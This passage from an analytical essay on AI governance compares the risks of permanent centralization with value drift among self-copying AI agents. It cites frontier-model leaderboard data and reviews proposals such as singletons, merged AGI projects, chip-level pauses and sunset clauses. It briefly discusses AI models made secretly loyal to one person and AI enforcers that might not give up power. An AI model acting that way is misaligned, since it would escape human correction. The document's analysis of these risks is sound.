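| *No exit from centralization* | | | |
| 100 years | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

After a century, centralization is far more common than drift in both versions, so how likely each error is to begin matters most to someone who cares mainly about the next hundred years. The two versions differ only in which state can be left, but over ten thousand years they have opposite results.

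Even a very small exit rate can make a large difference in the long run. The next table returns to the first version, in which centralized worlds can recover, and varies the chance of recovering from drift.

| Chance of recovering from drift, per decade | Drifted after a century | Drifted in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.9% | 83% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 33% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 5% |

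In the long run, the ratio of the time a world spends drifted to the time it spends plural equals the chance of entering drift divided by the chance of leaving it. If the chance of entering is 1 per cent and the chance of leaving is 0.1 per cent, the world spends ten times as long drifted as plural. Over a century, the chance of leaving hardly matters, because few worlds have drifted by then and those that have did so only a few decades earlier.

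Small exit rates matter a great deal, but they are almost impossible to measure. At 0.1 per cent per decade, the average wait for recovery is 10,000 years, which is longer than recorded history, so two people could agree about everything historians know and still disagree about whether the exit rate is zero.

If worlds could never leave either state, the chances of entering each one would decide the outcome. About 91 per cent of worlds would end up centralized and 9 per cent drifted. Centralization could be permanent if an authority's risk of losing power fell quickly enough as it aged.

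The first version also assumes that values cannot drift while a central authority is in charge. Periods of centralization therefore delay drift, which would otherwise take 1,000 years on average. But if one in ten centralized worlds that reopen has so few safeguards left that it drifts at once, the average falls back to 1,000 years.

### How concentrated is frontier AI now?

How long a language model stays the most capable is one sign of whether its developer is pulling away from the rest. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks.

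The leading company changes less often than this suggests, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. From August 2025 to April 2026, the leading model by Epoch's scores changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice, from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back. When OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in February, this count uses the higher score. Some leads were too small to be statistically significant.

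The competition has been close since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come closer to the frontier than at any time since February. The best model also depends on the task. When Astra took the overall lead, it scored 164 on software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

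Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. Under a stricter test of when a model has caught up, the gap was six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

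The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for public ones. Companies also withhold some of their most capable models, so outsiders can't include them in an index.

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's lead on the ECI has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. The percentages mean little, because the index has no natural zero. But the top model changes often, which supports his view that no company has a secure lead in the products it sells.

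They are weaker evidence about the future. A lead of a few weeks matters little while progress is steady, but could become decisive if progress accelerated as in the earlier example. Some acceleration may already be happening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. These are the company's own measurements, and it says people are still central to its research.

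Political power can also be concentrated even when companies compete. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. If the US government took control of the country's leading developers, it could quickly combine several competitors into one power. It would still have foreign rivals, and it could not control the open models already on other people's computers.

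## Which arrangements keep both errors correctable?

A policy meant to prevent one error can lead to the other, so several writers have looked for arrangements that keep both correctable. These arrangements all rely on somebody undoing a mistake later, and they fail if that person has by then lost the power or the desire to do so.

### An authority that mostly holds back

Bostrom suggested that a singleton might rarely intervene and could permit novelty and experiment, because it could still step in later if some development threatened its constitution. Nor would it have to eliminate agents that care only about growth. Many of them might be useful, as other species are to people, and the singleton could act only against those that were crowding out agents who live full lives, for instance by limiting how much they may own.

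Drift would then be correctable if the singleton acted in time. In the invented population where driven agents multiply 1.1 times as fast as the rest, suppose the singleton decides to act once they reach 10 per cent, but takes 30 rounds of copying to confirm the trend and agree on a response. By then driven agents would make up 66 per cent. Even a singleton with very few laws would therefore need a great deal of power if it planned to intervene late, because it would have to watch everyone continuously and keep enough force in reserve to defeat whatever had grown in the meantime.

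The singleton itself would be much harder for its subjects to correct. It would have no rivals, and officials charged with protecting its constitution could call any critic a threat to it. The founders could include an amendment procedure and put separate bodies in charge of monitoring and the use of force. But driven agents with a vote could use the same procedure, and they might be a majority by the time anyone tried to amend the constitution.

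Bostrom also sketched a smaller safeguard that needs no world authority. In a "safety pact", someone about to alter their own mind lets agents they trust reverse the change if the person would not have approved of it beforehand. An uploaded person could appoint a copy of themselves, which would still hold the old values and have a limited time to decide whether to restore them. But such pacts are voluntary, and agents who were driven from the start would have no reason to sign one.

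### Can a central order supply its own variety?

Competition produces variety, which helps a society find and correct its mistakes. A disease that destroys one strain of wheat may spare another, and a start-up may succeed with an idea that every large company rejected. An authority with no rivals would have to create this variety itself. Goldstein and Salib extend Hayek's argument to AI planners. Such planners could combine information about what people want but might have no way to get it, because people reveal much of it only by choosing among goods at different prices.

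The central authority could easily create some variation by telling a share of its agents to behave differently from the rest. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, with a league of agents, some of which had the sole task of finding weaknesses in the others. A central authority might even explore more efficiently than a market, where many firms try the same idea without knowing that others have already failed with it.

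It is harder to judge the results independently. AlphaStar's designers scored the agents on winning games, so the training could reveal new ways to win but not whether some other goal was better. If the same officials or the same AI model chooses every experiment and assesses every outcome, a single mistaken belief can spoil all the experiments. Large companies struggle to nurture start-ups partly because a good one may take customers from the main business. Loyal AI managers might not protect their own departments from such competition, but they would still judge new values by their existing ones.

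The centre could pay several assessors with different standards and let each support projects that the others reject. If it can dismiss assessors for findings it dislikes, this variety will last only as long as the centre tolerates it. Assessors it cannot dismiss are partly independent powers, which makes the arrangement closer to a federation. The centre could probably maintain many methods, but it could secure a variety of values only by giving up some of its power.

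### One AI project or several

Western governments would face a smaller version of this problem if they merged their AGI developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls the overall effect very unclear, but its tentative guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation might do this too. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinize each other's systems. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time for a pause, or it might prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up.

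The government could put checks on a single project, such as letting private companies compete to sell access to its models. But as Forethought points out, these checks would be policies, which makes them "easier to go back on". A company with competitors, by contrast, offers customers its best systems because it would otherwise lose business. A single project would also leave fewer outside experts able to discover that someone had made its models secretly loyal to one person.

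Merging several projects is probably easier than splitting one up, because whoever controls a single project can resist a split with the most advanced AI available. Keeping several projects therefore preserves the option to merge them later. However, each additional project gives thieves another set of weights to steal, and a theft can't be reversed. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend but would attract more determined attacks, and Forethought does not know which effect would be larger.

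Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue but need a central regulator's approval to train a significantly more capable system, much as Amodei has proposed for the United States. The regulator could stop a dangerous training run, and companies and voters could challenge the regulator. This second arrangement would fail if the companies captured the regulator or foreign developers ignored it.

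Allied countries might provide another check. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill says he would prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence rather than any single actor. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the AI chip supply chain. They could withhold supplies from a leader that abused its position, but only while the leader still needed them.

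### Elections and markets

Goldstein and Salib think democracies already have a good method of correcting errors. Voters who notice that things are going badly can vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance, so every policy is provisional. Citizens can also change the voting system or the constitution. Markets correct some mistakes too. Standard Oil and US Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its industry today, and the US government broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib argue that the ability to remove bad rulers will matter even more if the future becomes less predictable and dictators live longer.

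Elections protect people from central lock-in as long as the police and army, human or AI, obey the result. They are weaker against drift because they are slow. If agents were copied once a day, they would go through 1,461 rounds of copying between elections four years apart. In that time, a value that gave its holders a disadvantage of just over 0.6 per cent a round could fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population. Voters might not think anything had gone wrong, especially if they had picked up the new values from the agents that advised them. A regulator could act between elections, but only within its own country.

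AI voters would be a more direct problem, because whoever bought the most computing power could create the most votes. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could deny a vote to AI systems that only serve a human owner, cap AI systems' share of the total vote, or limit how fast they reproduce. They also suggest requiring new systems to differ at random in their politics, or to hold basic liberal values. They expect that many such rules would have to be part of a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

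Although they defend markets and elections, they also consider an entrenched limit on copying AI systems, which brings them close to the coordination advocates. The limit would protect elections within one country, so it would not need a world authority. But it would need an enforcer who could find out how many copies existed, and later voters would find it hard to remove.

### Favouring defensive technology

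Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, broadly favours faster technological progress, but wants inventions that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, to develop faster than inventions that help them do harm. Buterin (2025) restates this programme in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

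If the programme worked, it would bring the world closer to defence dominance, and small communities could safely fall behind economically. It doesn't require anyone to hold special powers, and funders who back the wrong technology can switch to another. But many inventions help attackers as well as defenders. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful both to the engineers who fix them and to the criminals who exploit them. Any form of defence dominance would also protect tyrannies and communities whose values had already drifted.

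Buterin accepts that defence might not be enough against superintelligent AI. According to Coinlive, he proposes legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a global "soft pause" built into industrial hardware. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not exempt a friendly government. Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign, and all three would have to sign to end it.

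No official could make such a pause permanent just by failing to act on other people's computers, because the pause would affect everyone, including the most powerful governments, which would want it to end. But one of the three bodies could use its control over the world's computing to extort concessions, and a government that expected this might secretly build chips without the lock. Older chips would not have the lock either.

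Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that Buterin warns in a later essay that economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to keep the powerful in check. He proposes making the powerful share their technology and using "adversarial interoperability", which lets outsiders build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. Spreading AI models this way would make central lock-in easier to escape. It would also make a limit on copying harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

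### Agreements with an end date

If nobody yet knows which rules are right, people could agree to let them expire. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. The period could also depend on how much computing AI systems had done, which would suit a world where they think far faster than people. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

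MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary.

Two countries could do the same with a fixed-term treaty that AI systems enforce. Neither could break it during the term, but either could refuse to renew it, and the enforcers would then stand down. Forethought's work on path-dependence suggests that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid a war, and that it need not last indefinitely. The enforcers would have to give up their power as reliably as they used it. Each country might also spend the last years of the term secretly preparing for its end, and a country that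 had become much weaker might not dare to refuse renewal.

Shorter terms give people more chances to end an arrangement. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for one month, then deciding whether to extend the pause by a month or more. He also imagines a global convention adopting a constitution for one year while it works on a better one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of renewal were always 90 per cent. On average, a one-month pause would then last ten months, and a 20-year treaty would last 200 years.

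One reader who commented on the proposal expected people who want faster progress to oppose even a short pause, because they would see it as the start of a very long one. Another, Jacob Watts, said that a series of longer and longer constitutions could be a gradual slide into lock-in. It would help to know whether members could still refuse the next renewal without suffering for it, since the number of renewals would not show whether such a slide was happening.

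### How temporary measures have fared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for 25 years. Members could then extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but could not let it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, though some countries without nuclear weapons had preferred fixed periods, which would have let them keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. A member can still leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

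Emergency powers have often lasted for decades. Under US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 40 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency over the Mexican border. Egypt's parliament repeatedly renewed the emergency law that President Mubarak used from 1981. The law lapsed only in 2012, the year after an uprising removed him.

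Other restrictions have ended on time. A US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 after ten years because Congress did not renew it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The US government relaxed these over the following years as the work proved safer than the biologists had feared.

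*Sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, explains that legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, but the law becomes permanent when political conditions change or the review omits critical information. In the largest trial, 36 US states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Some later repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

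These well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often a temporary limit on AI would become permanent. They do suggest that whether a limit lasts depends partly on who has to act. The US president can renew an emergency and gains power from it. The weapons ban needed a new vote in Congress, so its opponents could win by preventing one. The biologists wanted to get back to work. An AI agency that could renew its own powers would probably keep them, but if a legislature had to renew them against the wishes of a rich industry, they might lapse even if still needed.

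A limit on AI would be riskier than any of these measures in one respect, because a lapse could be harder to reverse. Congress could have restored the weapons ban a year after it lapsed and stopped new sales again. If a ban on copying AI systems lapsed for a year, the driven agents could be in the majority by the time anyone tried to restore it.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Ord proposed a long reflection that would postpone the biggest decisions. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate, perhaps for centuries, what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia, which his *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines as an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, "whatever that might look like". Among other things, a viatopia would have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, and people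 able and willing to reflect on their values.

MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its basic structures. People could change their conclusions as often as they liked, but the procedures for reaching them would be protected. Somebody would have to decide which proposals were new conclusions and which were attacks on the procedures, and they could misuse that power, much as the officials of a minimal singleton could.

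Goldstein and Salib object that such plans sound liberal but may be illiberal in practice. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, and that growth would transform society while the reflection was still under way. To finish reflecting before the changes came, humanity would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and the settlement of space. These restrictions would also bind people who disagreed or had already made up their minds. If the long reflection only means the debate that free societies already have, Goldstein and Salib don't see what it adds.

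A superintelligent AI might do centuries of reflection in an hour. But people would then have to either force everyone to obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or leave everyone free to ignore them, in which case the reflection might not change much.

Goldstein and Salib also criticize MacAskill's more formal definition, under which a viatopia has at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best outcome. In their hypothetical example, a well-meaning group that seized permanent power would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent of the possible value, while a liberal society would certainly reach 45 per cent. The coup is worth only 10 per cent on average, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. This is a good reason not to use the threshold to choose between policies, but it is less damaging to MacAskill's recommendations, since his first suggestion for keeping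 options open is to prevent autocracy.

The objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. If competition continues while people reflect, the people who finish may have different values from those who started, but anyone who stops the competition controls the conditions under which everyone else reflects. A shorter or narrower delay, such as an agreement not to claim resources in space for 20 years, would need less force but leave competition on Earth unchanged.

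### Strong enough to work, easy enough to repeal

A limit that stops selection has to stay in force, because one lapse could undo decades of restraint, but an abusive limit should be easy to end. The table shows how these aims conflict, using invented chances of repeal and assuming that legislators are equally likely to repeal a good limit and a bad one.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance that a good limit lasts 50 years | Time until half of bad limits have ended |
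|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 14 years |
| 0.5% | 78% | 138 years |
| 0.05% | 98% | 1,386 years |

The conflict would be milder if bad limits were easier to repeal than good ones. Independent courts, a free press and reviews based on published evidence help with this, as would giving the decision on renewal to people who neither work for the enforcer nor profit from AI.

But AI could also make good limits easier to repeal than bad ones. A limit that works costs developers money, so they will keep lobbying against it. The safer it makes the world, the less voters may see the need for it. If a limit becomes abusive, its enforcers gain more power to prevent repeal. Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would make it harder for developers to get a good limit repealed, but would let a third of the legislature keep an abusive agency in place. Automatic expiry would remove that protection, but would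 let developers end a good limit by blocking a single renewal vote.
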